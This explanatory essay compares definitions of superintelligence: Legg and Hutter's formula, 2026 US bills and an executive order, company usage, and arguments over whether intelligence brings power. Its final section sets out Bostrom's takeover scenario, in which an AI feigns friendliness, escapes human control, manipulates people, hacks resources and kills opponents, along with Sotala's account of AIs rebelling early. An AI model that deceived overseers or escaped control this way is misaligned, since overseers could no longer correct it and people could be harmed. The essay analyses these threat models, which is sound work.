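Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and chooses its next action.
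- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a job. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
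- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the sum of all its expected rewards after weighting.

The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter defend this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but 58 would be the wrong answer on an intelligence test. The weights are meant to reward agents that expect the world to be simple when they have no reason to think otherwise.

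Suppose there were only three environments and two agents, a chess specialist and a generalist that learns simple patterns. The values of K here are far smaller than real ones would be.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press whichever button is lit | 1 | 1/2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 2 | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

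The specialist scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03, or about 0.18. The generalist scores 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.003, or about 0.65. Perfect chess is worth at most 1/32, so it can't make up for failing at the buttons. Legg and Hutter conclude that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low for the same reason. AIXI has the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

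Nobody can calculate these scores exactly for a real agent, because nobody can calculate K in general. Proving that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time without producing anything, and no general method can determine whether such a program will eventually stop. A search can therefore find shorter descriptions without ever establishing that it has found the shortest. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter accept these limits and present the formula as a definition that a practical test could only approximate.

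The weights have attracted more serious criticism. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. Scores also depend on the choice of reference computer. A machine designed around chess might need very little code for the rules of chess and a lot for the lit button. If the two swap their values of K in the example, the specialist scores about 0.56 and the generalist 0.28, although neither agent has changed. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), which Hutter co-wrote, proves that with a suitably perverse choice of computer, AIXI scores close to the minimum and any computable agent can score close to the maximum.

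The measure also lacks a human score. Legg and Hutter suspect that people may not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. Without a human score, the scale has no point at which superintelligence begins, and a government cannot use the formula to determine how far a particular system exceeds human ability.

### Hard cases

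The table of AGI levels lists the chess program Stockfish as superhuman, but only as a narrow system. Bostrom's definition excludes Stockfish because it is useless in nearly every domain other than chess.

A large corporation is harder to classify. An aircraft manufacturer already outperforms every individual at some very demanding work, since no single person could design, certify and manufacture an airliner. Bostrom's 1998 paper excluded companies because they are not intellects. His book allows collectives to qualify, but only if they vastly surpass every cognitive system that exists today, which rules out any present company. *Superintelligence 5* adds that organisations are slow. An employee who tries to stop someone stealing chewing gum from a shop thinks no faster than anyone else, and the company contributes only the procedures it worked out months or years before. Genewein and colleagues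 measure superintelligence partly against corporations. Outperforming individuals does not give a corporation control of the world, because it faces other corporations and governments of similar ability.

If humanity as a whole counted as a single cognitive system, it would meet the EA Forum's definition of superintelligence, because it vastly outperforms any individual. It could not meet a definition that requires a system to outperform humanity as a whole.

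An average mind running 10,000 times faster would be a speed superintelligence, but it might not meet Bostrom's general definition. It could do 10,000 years of study in one calendar year, enough to train for every profession in turn. It would easily win any contest with a deadline, but if there were no deadline, a great mathematician might still find an idea that it would not. Whether more thinking time can make up for less talent is an empirical question, and human lives are too short to provide much evidence. Someone who thinks it can will expect superintelligence soon after AGI, because making a mind faster is easier than making it more talented.

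A system that answers questions but never acts could satisfy Bostrom's definition, since its answers are cognitive performance. It would not satisfy Amodei's, which requires more than a "smart thing you talk to" and includes the ability to act through a computer. Two people could therefore agree that superintelligence had arrived but disagree about whether it could act without a human to carry out its suggestions.

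The last case, a system that solves open mathematical problems but fails at ordinary tasks, is the closest to existing technology. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had solved a problem open for roughly 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving it, as it does for six other problems. According to the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can develop a singularity, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The institute states the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have proved the two which state that a smooth flow can break down. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize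 problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked at once for about 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages.

The result is probably correct, but the written paper still needs work. Two days after the announcement, IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay institute had not accepted it. Later that month, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof to be technically correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. OpenAI had also released a version in Lean, a system that checks every logical step. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics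 does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The version without any outside force remained open until at least November. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had worked on related problems for nearly a year, posted a paper claiming a breakdown in that case too. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the computer-checked statement matched the actual problem, and that Alpöge and Buckmaster had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

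If OpenAI's proof stands, its system did in four days what a field of human experts had not done in decades. That comes close to the standard of Genewein and colleagues for one task, although the field never assigned tens of thousands of coordinated experts to the problem, and NPR reports that mathematicians were already closing in on a solution. OpenAI set the system to work on all six unsolved Clay problems and announced a solution to only one. It had not released the model, so outsiders couldn't test how well it did ordinary work.

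Judging by other models, such a system could be very uneven. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described systems as "still spikey" even though they outperformed the smartest humans in some intellectual competitions. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the practical weaknesses of today's models. A system with these weaknesses would not meet any of the broad definitions in the table, even if it excelled at proving theorems.

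Like the first AGI, the first superintelligence would probably be uneven, since its weaker abilities would be the last to pass the threshold. It could be barely adequate at managing a hotel and far better than anyone at cryptography.

### Is intelligence a single scale?

Calling one mind greatly superior to another seems to assume that intelligence is a quantity and that one of them has more of it. Critics reply that intelligence is made up of many separate abilities, and that no common unit measures both a gift for languages and a gift for engineering. IQ scores don't provide one. Legg and Hutter explain that an IQ expresses a person's performance relative to a population, so it is a poor measure for machines that might be many orders of magnitude ahead of one another. Their own measure produces a single number, but that number depends on the choice of weights.

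Bostrom's definition can work without a common scale. An athlete who beats her opponent in all ten events of a decathlon is the better athlete under any sensible scoring system. The scoring matters only if each athlete wins some events. Similarly, a system that outperformed people in every domain would be superior however anyone weighted the domains. The word "virtually" in the definition weakens this argument slightly, because a critic could put most of the weight on the exceptions. She would then need to explain why those few domains matter so much.

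The objection is a bigger problem for the idea of a race to superintelligence, because rival AI systems are likely to have different strengths. If the best American system were better at software and the best Chinese one at controlling robots, which one was ahead would depend on which abilities were counted. The leader is easy to identify only if one system is better at nearly everything, or if a single ability, such as AI research, matters far more than the rest.

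### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks leave no room for superhuman skill. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. A child who has learned this does as well as AIXI. If enough domains resemble the coin game, no system can greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains, because people already perform near the limit in those.

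Genewein and colleagues accept that superintelligence would have limits. It could not send signals faster than light, and it would have to wait for any experiment it couldn't simulate accurately. It would also lack information that nobody had collected, and some problems would take too much computation to solve exactly. But they point out that it is hard to infer much from these limits about particular achievements, such as curing ageing. The computational limits often apply only to the worst cases, and approximate solutions can be very good in practice.

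An apparent ceiling may also reflect the players' limited knowledge. If each of the two coins in the game lands heads nine times in ten, a player who always guesses one head is right only 18% of the time, while a player who notices the bias and guesses two is right 81% of the time. A more intelligent player notices the bias sooner. Where accuracy can't improve any further, a machine can still be faster or cheaper. The ceilings that remain are probably compatible with Bostrom's definition, since it already allows for exceptions.

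The control argument is more vulnerable, because conflict often involves chance and hidden information. In another example from Legg and Hutter, a man offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands each over if you say yes. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer. But he has secretly decided to shoot you if you say yes to that one, and a less intelligent player who says no survives. More intelligence would not help without some clue to his plan. A weaker opponent can even deliberately limit how much intelligence helps. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who rolls a die to choose each move will break even on average against any opponent, however intelligent. Few real conflicts are that simple, but a state that expected to be outthought would have good reason to make some of its decisions unpredictable.

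## Superintelligence defined by power, and the word in law and politics

A system could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and have no power over anyone, because the definition covers only cognitive performance. Some politicians instead define the word by what a machine could do to a government, or by whether people could still switch it off. If superintelligence means a machine that can overthrow governments, it brings power by definition, and the open question is whether anyone can build one.

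### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose one. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The definition of superintelligence would therefore help determine who could be punished.

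The definition has two parts, the first about performance and the second about power. They are joined by "or", so a system needs to meet only one. Sanders and Casar first described both parts on September 3, in a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and in a press release from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. They changed the wording when they introduced the bill on September 23. The new wording appears in a release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

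| Document | Performance test | Power test |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, September 3 | Matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks | Can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government |
| Press release, September 3 | Surpasses human intelligence | Can overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
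| Press release, September 23 | Exceeds humans across "most" domains | Can destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The text of the bill follows the last version closely, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

Most researchers use "AGI" to mean a machine that matches people across a broad range of tasks, so the first summary would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. It might even have banned an existing product, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the summary came out, and Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

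Changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds" raises the bar very little. A model that equals the typical professional in 60 of 100 fields and is hopeless in the other 40 would count as superintelligence under the earlier wording, because it matches humans across most fields, but not under the later one. If its developer made it slightly better in each of the 60, it would count under both, although it would still be hopeless in the other 40. Bostrom's definition excludes both versions of the model because it requires a system to exceed humans "greatly" and in "virtually all" domains.

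Which humans the AI must exceed matters more than the verb, and the sponsors' documents don't specify them. The average adult can't read an X-ray or draft a contract, so a model could exceed the average adult in most professional fields without being very good at any of them. Exceeding the best specialist in each field would be far harder. The sponsors may want a low bar, because a ban that applied only after someone had built a dangerous machine would come too late. But the bill has other provisions for that. It would pause work on systems whose training took 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. It would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify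 their own functions.

The power test covers a different set of machines. A system that could engineer and spread a pathogen deadly enough to destroy humanity would count as superintelligent even if it were useless at everything else. Whether a system passes also depends on the world around it. A model that could shut down the electricity grid for long enough to bring down the government would pass, but it would no longer pass if the utilities installed manual controls that it couldn't reach. Applying the test therefore requires predicting how armies, companies and the public would respond to an attack, not just examining the model. People who disagree about whether superintelligence would bring control disagree about these responses.

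Even a system that passed might fall well short of controlling the world. The sponsors count overthrowing the federal government as a way of disempowering humanity, but that would leave every other government in place.

Lawmakers can reasonably define a banned machine by the harm it could do, as they do with explosives. But it would be a mistake to then cite that definition as evidence that advanced AI can do that harm.

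The sponsors explain the word differently. In a clip transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described artificial superintelligence as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". Sanders told the Associated Press that a superintelligence could act independently of human control once it became smarter than people, according to the *Los Angeles Times*' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders treats loss of control as a possible result of superintelligence, while Casar makes it part of the definition, so by his account nobody could win a race to superintelligence and remain in charge of it. Casar's own bill would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with his description, since officials would struggle to destroy a machine that people can't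 turn off.

The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but the two versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, were still in committee afterwards, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. If they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, they will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce them again.

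### The Hawley–Blumenthal definition

An older bill had already used the phrase "match or exceed". Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
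- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to alter or improve itself without help, and so "plausibly circumvent" the people meant to control it.

The Sanders–Casar summary of September 3 repeats so much of this language that the drafters probably borrowed it. But they left out the requirements of autonomy and self-modification, which exclude a human-level system that people can manage.

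The two bills and Bostrom would classify some systems quite differently.

| System | Sanders–Casar (September 23) | Hawley–Blumenthal | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals an educated adult at most tasks, but cannot alter itself | Probably not | No | No |
| Answers every question better than any expert, but never acts | Yes | Only if someone could easily turn it into an agent able to alter itself | Yes |
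| Could wipe out humanity with a pathogen, but is useless at anything else | Yes | No | No |
| Far better than people at everything, but cannot escape control | Yes | No | Yes |

A government that hopes to rule the world with superintelligence wants the machine in the last row, which would stay under its control. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, that machine isn't a superintelligence, because the term covers only machines that might plausibly escape their owner's control. Such a machine would be a poor tool for ruling. The definition is still milder than Casar's in this respect, since a machine that could plausibly escape might still obey in practice.

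The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't ban superintelligence, so its vague terms would do less damage. Developers whose systems took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold, would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Those who refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". Nationalisation would transfer a superintelligent system from a company to the state, but wouldn't ensure that the state could control it.

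### The order that renamed artificial intelligence

On September 22, 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that artificial intelligence would now be called "super intelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his reason, that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake". The same day he revised his slogan about the race with China. In Roll Call's transcription, he began with "Whoever wins AI" and finished with "whoever wins superintelligence wins". He had changed only the word, though the new version looks closer to the theorists' claim. He was still talking about the technology in which, he said, America already leads.

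The White House published Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, turning the announcement into policy. Nordangård's newsletter *Donald Trump and World Economic Forum are externalizing the Superintelligence (SI)* quotes its main instruction, under which the executive branch is to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and "will not acknowledge" the old terms. The instruction matches what Trump had announced at the United Nations, though Nordangård's theory that the order serves a World Economic Forum plan has little support. Business Today quotes another part of the order, under which the new term is meant to change, widen or replace the definition of AI now in federal law. The administration had not supplied a new definition by the end of September, so the new name still had the old meaning.

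The old meaning is very broad. A federal statute of 2020 defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans, and Hawley and Blumenthal use much the same wording for ordinary AI. A spam filter arguably qualifies, so it could be called "Super Intelligence" in federal documents, although no existing machine meets Bostrom's definition.

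The double meaning has already confused the political argument. At the United Nations, Trump promised to encourage superintelligence and not to rein it in. Casar replied that Trump wanted to encourage it even though experts were warning that it could kill countless people. Common Dreams concluded from Trump's remarks that he didn't know the word had a specific meaning in AI. If so, Casar was answering something Trump hadn't meant. A voter who heard only this exchange would think the president had endorsed a machine able to overthrow him. The two still disagree about policy, since Trump also opposes a pause on the most advanced systems.

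### Company uses of the word

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". He meant AI that could improve itself and vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* explained that he wasn't using the word in Trump's sense. Wang warned that people might lose control of superintelligence, and he rejected any "handover" of society to AI.

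Meta also uses the word for something it hopes to offer the public. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defines superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". That is stricter than Bostrom's definition because it allows no exceptions. But the company's stated goal is "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each user pursue her own aims. If a billion people had one, none of them would gain an advantage over the others simply by having it. The assistant would be personal in that each user gives it tasks, but Meta would run the computers and could withdraw or alter the service, which might give the company an advantage over all its users.

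Microsoft's version is "humanist superintelligence". Suleyman, who leads its AI division, uses the phrase for very advanced AI that stays within limits, serves people and tends to specialise in particular problems. A specialised system would not meet his own definition of superintelligence, which covers all tasks. He also makes human control part of the definition of humanist superintelligence, whereas Casar defines superintelligence as uncontrollable. Neither definition helps an engineer keep an actual system under control.

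### Patel's argument about heads of state

Power can enter the definition less visibly, through the meaning of "intelligence". If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals in the world, a superintelligence would be very good at achieving its goals, including when people tried to stop it. That is power, so the statement that superintelligence brings power would be true by definition and therefore uninformative.

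In an essay, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel grants that these men are competent and clever, but says nobody who imagines a superintelligence pictures a more extreme version of Trump. By the same definition, Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel concluded that he had in effect defined intelligence as power.

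The alternative is to define intelligence as skill with abstract ideas. This avoids the absurd result but weakens the link to power. The most powerful people are not the best at abstract reasoning. "The physicists are not running the world", writes Patel, who suspects that extreme power may be less closely correlated with abstract reasoning than with height. He traces the power of presidents mainly to authority and trust. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. Companies mostly train AI on valuable tasks such as coding, and he sees no strong connection between such skills and power.

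One reader replied below the essay that intelligence can matter a great deal even if the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. The reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether Trump would achieve more with ten extra IQ points. A calculation supports the reader's point. Among a million people in whom intelligence and power both follow a bell curve and have a substantial correlation of 0.5, the most powerful person would have an expected IQ of about 136, and roughly 7,500 people would have a higher one. So Patel's observation about heads of state is compatible with intelligence being one of the main sources of power.

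The correlation describes people who differ by a few dozen IQ points, so it doesn't show that a mind far beyond the human range would be far more powerful than any human. For such a mind, the relation might continue, or it might level off because something else, such as the loyalty of an army, becomes the limiting factor. Neither Patel's examples nor the reader's can show which would happen.

Another reader objects that Patel's idea of intelligence is too narrow, because gaining power takes a wider set of abilities than science and engineering. This is a good objection to conclusions about superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, since his definition includes social skills. It is a weaker objection to predictions about the systems companies are building now, which might become superhuman at coding long before they become superhuman at winning elections. Patel accepts that developers could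 in principle give a machine whatever skills and drives Trump has.

Patel also points out that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, while a country with many people like him built a global empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that IQ predicts the success of nations much better than that of individuals. Other researchers dispute the national IQ figures, partly because good schools and nutrition raise test scores, so wealth may be partly a cause of high scores as well as a result. From the Trevithick example, which doesn't depend on those figures, Patel concludes that automated companies will outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and that no single AI will outthink the rest of the world.

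A third reader agrees about groups but isn't reassured. The reader argues that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and pass its memories to the copies, and that AI systems can communicate more easily with one another than with people. This is the strongest reply to Patel's position because it accepts his account of how intelligence becomes power and argues that machines are better suited to that process than humans are. But it doesn't show that one actor would control all the copies, or that the copies would work together as well as a country does.

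A definition based on goals can also avoid ranking Stalin first by averaging an agent's success over a vast range of environments, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. Judging how much of Stalin's success came from his intelligence would then mean imagining him starting again in many other lives, as a farmer, a sailor or a clerk in a country without a revolution. On this approach, intelligence is what an agent keeps when its situation changes, while power also depends on the situation. A superintelligence would do better than people from most starting points, but it could still lose from a bad one, such as a locked server with no network connection.

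### How an argument slides from one sense to the other

Switching between the performance sense and the power sense can make a weak argument look sound. For example:

1. AI companies are close to building superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence can achieve its goals against any opposition.
3. So the first company to build one will be able to control the world.

The evidence for the first statement concerns performance, such as new proofs and better code. That statement may be true if superintelligence means a machine that greatly outperforms people at cognitive tasks, but the second statement then needs an argument. Defining superintelligence as a machine that nobody can stop makes the second statement true by definition, but the evidence then no longer supports the first, because a proof about the flow of fluids doesn't show that a machine could defeat an army. The conclusion also assumes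 that the machine would have the company's goals.

Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, distinguishes between the two senses of the word. In NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, he describes some current models as "in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, but says their abilities are uneven and they still lack common sense in some respects. Under the Sanders–Casar definition, the first remark alone could be taken to mean that OpenAI already has a machine able to overthrow the government. Turner names persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the abilities that would matter most in a system that didn't reliably follow human intentions. He expects strategic thinking to improve if people give AI systems tasks such as running a company.

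## World control and the argument that superintelligence brings it

People who expect superintelligence to bring control of the world disagree about how much control it would bring and how the system or its owner would get it. Most of the vocabulary for this debate comes from Bostrom.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. Because the definition includes "other advantages", allies, money or geography can make up for a smaller lead in technology. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on when it is held. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to dominate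 the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. Similarly, an AI that could overwhelm the defences of 2026 might fail against those of 2036, which other AI systems would have helped to build.

A state can have such an advantage and not use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, the plan collapsed when Stalin saw that countries aligned with America could easily outvote his own. The United States then let its monopoly lapse without a war, although even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, had proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The small early stockpile was probably not decisive in Bostrom's sense, since the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and industry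 to Germany.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and would have effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

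Bostrom considers a singleton a plausible result if one agency gains a decisive lead in AI, because that agency could use its technology to stop others from catching up. The singleton might then last indefinitely if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. But a singleton need not start with a decisive advantage, or with AI. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers into nation states and international organisations. Because that prediction covers singletons of every kind, people overstate what it shows when they quote it as support for the claim about superintelligence.

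### Degrees of control

People who talk about control of the world can mean anything from the power to wreck it to the power to run it.

| Degree | What its holder can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Kill or harm people on a global scale | A group with an engineered pathogen |
| Veto | Stop others from taking particular actions | A small nuclear power that deters invasion |
| Coercion | Make others do what they would otherwise refuse to do | A navy that blockades a port until the government signs a treaty |
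| Government | Settle the world's main affairs, and go on doing so | None so far |

Sotala's weaker term, "major strategic advantage", fits the first row. It means an advantage sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk, defined as a risk of serious damage to human well-being across the globe and at least ten million deaths. He introduced the term because an AI that launched its plan too early and killed hundreds of millions of people would matter a great deal even if it never came close to ruling the world. Such an advantage does not require superintelligence. Sotala notes that a person with the authority to launch a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war.

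The power to destroy lets its holder stop others from acting if they believe the threat. Nuclear missiles can deter an invasion because the would-be invader can comply simply by not attacking. They are much less useful for making a nuclear-armed rival hand over a province, since carrying out the threat would start a war that could destroy both countries. The EA Forum entry likewise suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than a threat of destruction, and may require safety from every present and future attack.

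In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue its adversaries, but their nuclear deterrents would still work. It could probably dictate terms to most countries, but it would still have to bargain with the other nuclear powers. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overcome those deterrents as well, so it would decide its rivals' fate.

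Only the last row of the table describes full control of the world, meaning the ability to settle its main outcomes in a way that no coalition of rivals can reverse. Such control doesn't require an emperor, or even a visible government. Bostrom imagines a machine singleton that people would hardly notice from day to day, because it would only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and leave the rest to them.

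### The five premises

The argument that superintelligence would bring this much control has five premises:

1. **Lead.** One actor is far ahead of all its rivals combined.
2. **Aim.** The superintelligent system, or the person, company or state that directs it, seeks control.
3. **Authority.** That actor gains a hold on the institutions whose orders people follow, such as armies, ministries and banks.
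4. **Resources.** It can turn thought into material strength fast enough.
5. **Rivals.** It can overcome armed opponents and keep them down.

Reaching superintelligence first does not guarantee a lead large enough to take control of the world, because the runner-up might be a week behind, or several runners-up might pool their resources. The lead also has to be in the abilities needed for a takeover, and critics doubt that any one developer could keep such a broad advantage to itself.

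The second premise is easy to overlook because people who compete for power tend to assume that everyone else wants it too. A company might prefer to sell its superintelligence as a service, and a system might have no ambitions at all. According to Dialogue Review, Bostrom replies that many of the things that hold people back from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to an artificial system. For example, few people would stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, since losing their home would hurt more than a second home would please them. A system that valued every unit of resources equally would not have this reason to refuse, and it would accept the bet at slightly better odds.

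Authority and resources are different ways of getting things done. A president has authority because soldiers and officials act on what she says. A factory owner with a million robots would have resources, and the robots would work for him whether or not anyone recognised his right to rule. Critics of the third premise expect institutions to ignore or restrain a machine. Critics of the fourth point out that mines, power stations and experiments take time, however clever their designer is. "Fast enough" in the fourth premise means before rivals catch up or attack.

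The fifth premise covers both winning and staying in power. Other states have nuclear weapons and could also attack or sabotage a dangerous project before it succeeded. A winner who defeated them all but lost control to a rebellion ten years later would have held a decisive advantage only temporarily.

### Bostrom's superpowers and takeover scenario

In his 2014 book, Bostrom described six skills that would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, another summary from the online reading group, lists their uses. Each skill mainly supports one or two of the premises.

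| "Superpower" | Use in a takeover | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | Lead |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | Rivals |
| Social manipulation | Escaping control, winning support, steering people's decisions | Authority |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control | Resources |
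| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance and space transport | Resources, Rivals |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the takeover | Resources |

None of the six gives a system the aim of controlling the world. A system with all of them could spend its time on cancer research instead, if that was its goal or its owner told it to.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that hacked far better than any human would count as superintelligent in that domain, but it would lack the hacking superpower if the world's security teams and their own AI systems could together keep it out. A system could therefore meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and have no superpowers. He can partly answer this problem because an AI can use one skill to develop others.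 An AI that was extraordinarily good at AI research, for example, might build itself the social skills it lacked.

His takeover scenario has four stages. In the "pre-criticality" stage, researchers build a seed AI, a system that can improve itself, and it becomes increasingly helpful in doing so. This stage needs none of the five premises, only the assumption that such a system is possible. The AI gains its lead in the second stage, "recursive self-improvement", when it becomes the main force behind its own progress and brings about an intelligence explosion. It may also acquire any superpowers it lacked.

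During "covert preparation", the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes from human control if it needs to. This stage assumes that the AI has goals its makers would not want, since otherwise it would have no reason to pretend. The AI would also gather resources and get people in authority to act on its behalf, whether or not they knew it. In "overt implementation", it carries out the plan and has to defeat its rivals for the first time, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

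The secrecy of the third stage makes the fourth much easier, because people don't mobilise against a threat they don't know about. A government that hoped to dominate the world with superintelligence would find it harder to keep its plans secret, because its rivals' intelligence services already watch it. The scenario therefore fits an AI acting alone better than it fits a state, and it supports the political slogan less than its fame suggests.

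Sotala doubts that an AI would always wait until victory was certain. Suppose two AI systems could each achieve a decisive advantage with enough preparation. The longer one waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act while its chances are still poor. An AI might also rebel only to gain some independence, or to protect itself from a more powerful AI. These cases could easily end in catastrophe without leaving anyone in control.

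Bostrom also asks what abilities a "wise singleton" would need to take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to risks to its survival, and "singleton" here means well coordinated and unopposed. He thinks present-day human intelligence would be enough. If he is right, the difficult step is becoming a singleton rather than becoming more intelligent, and his calculation assumes that step has already happened.

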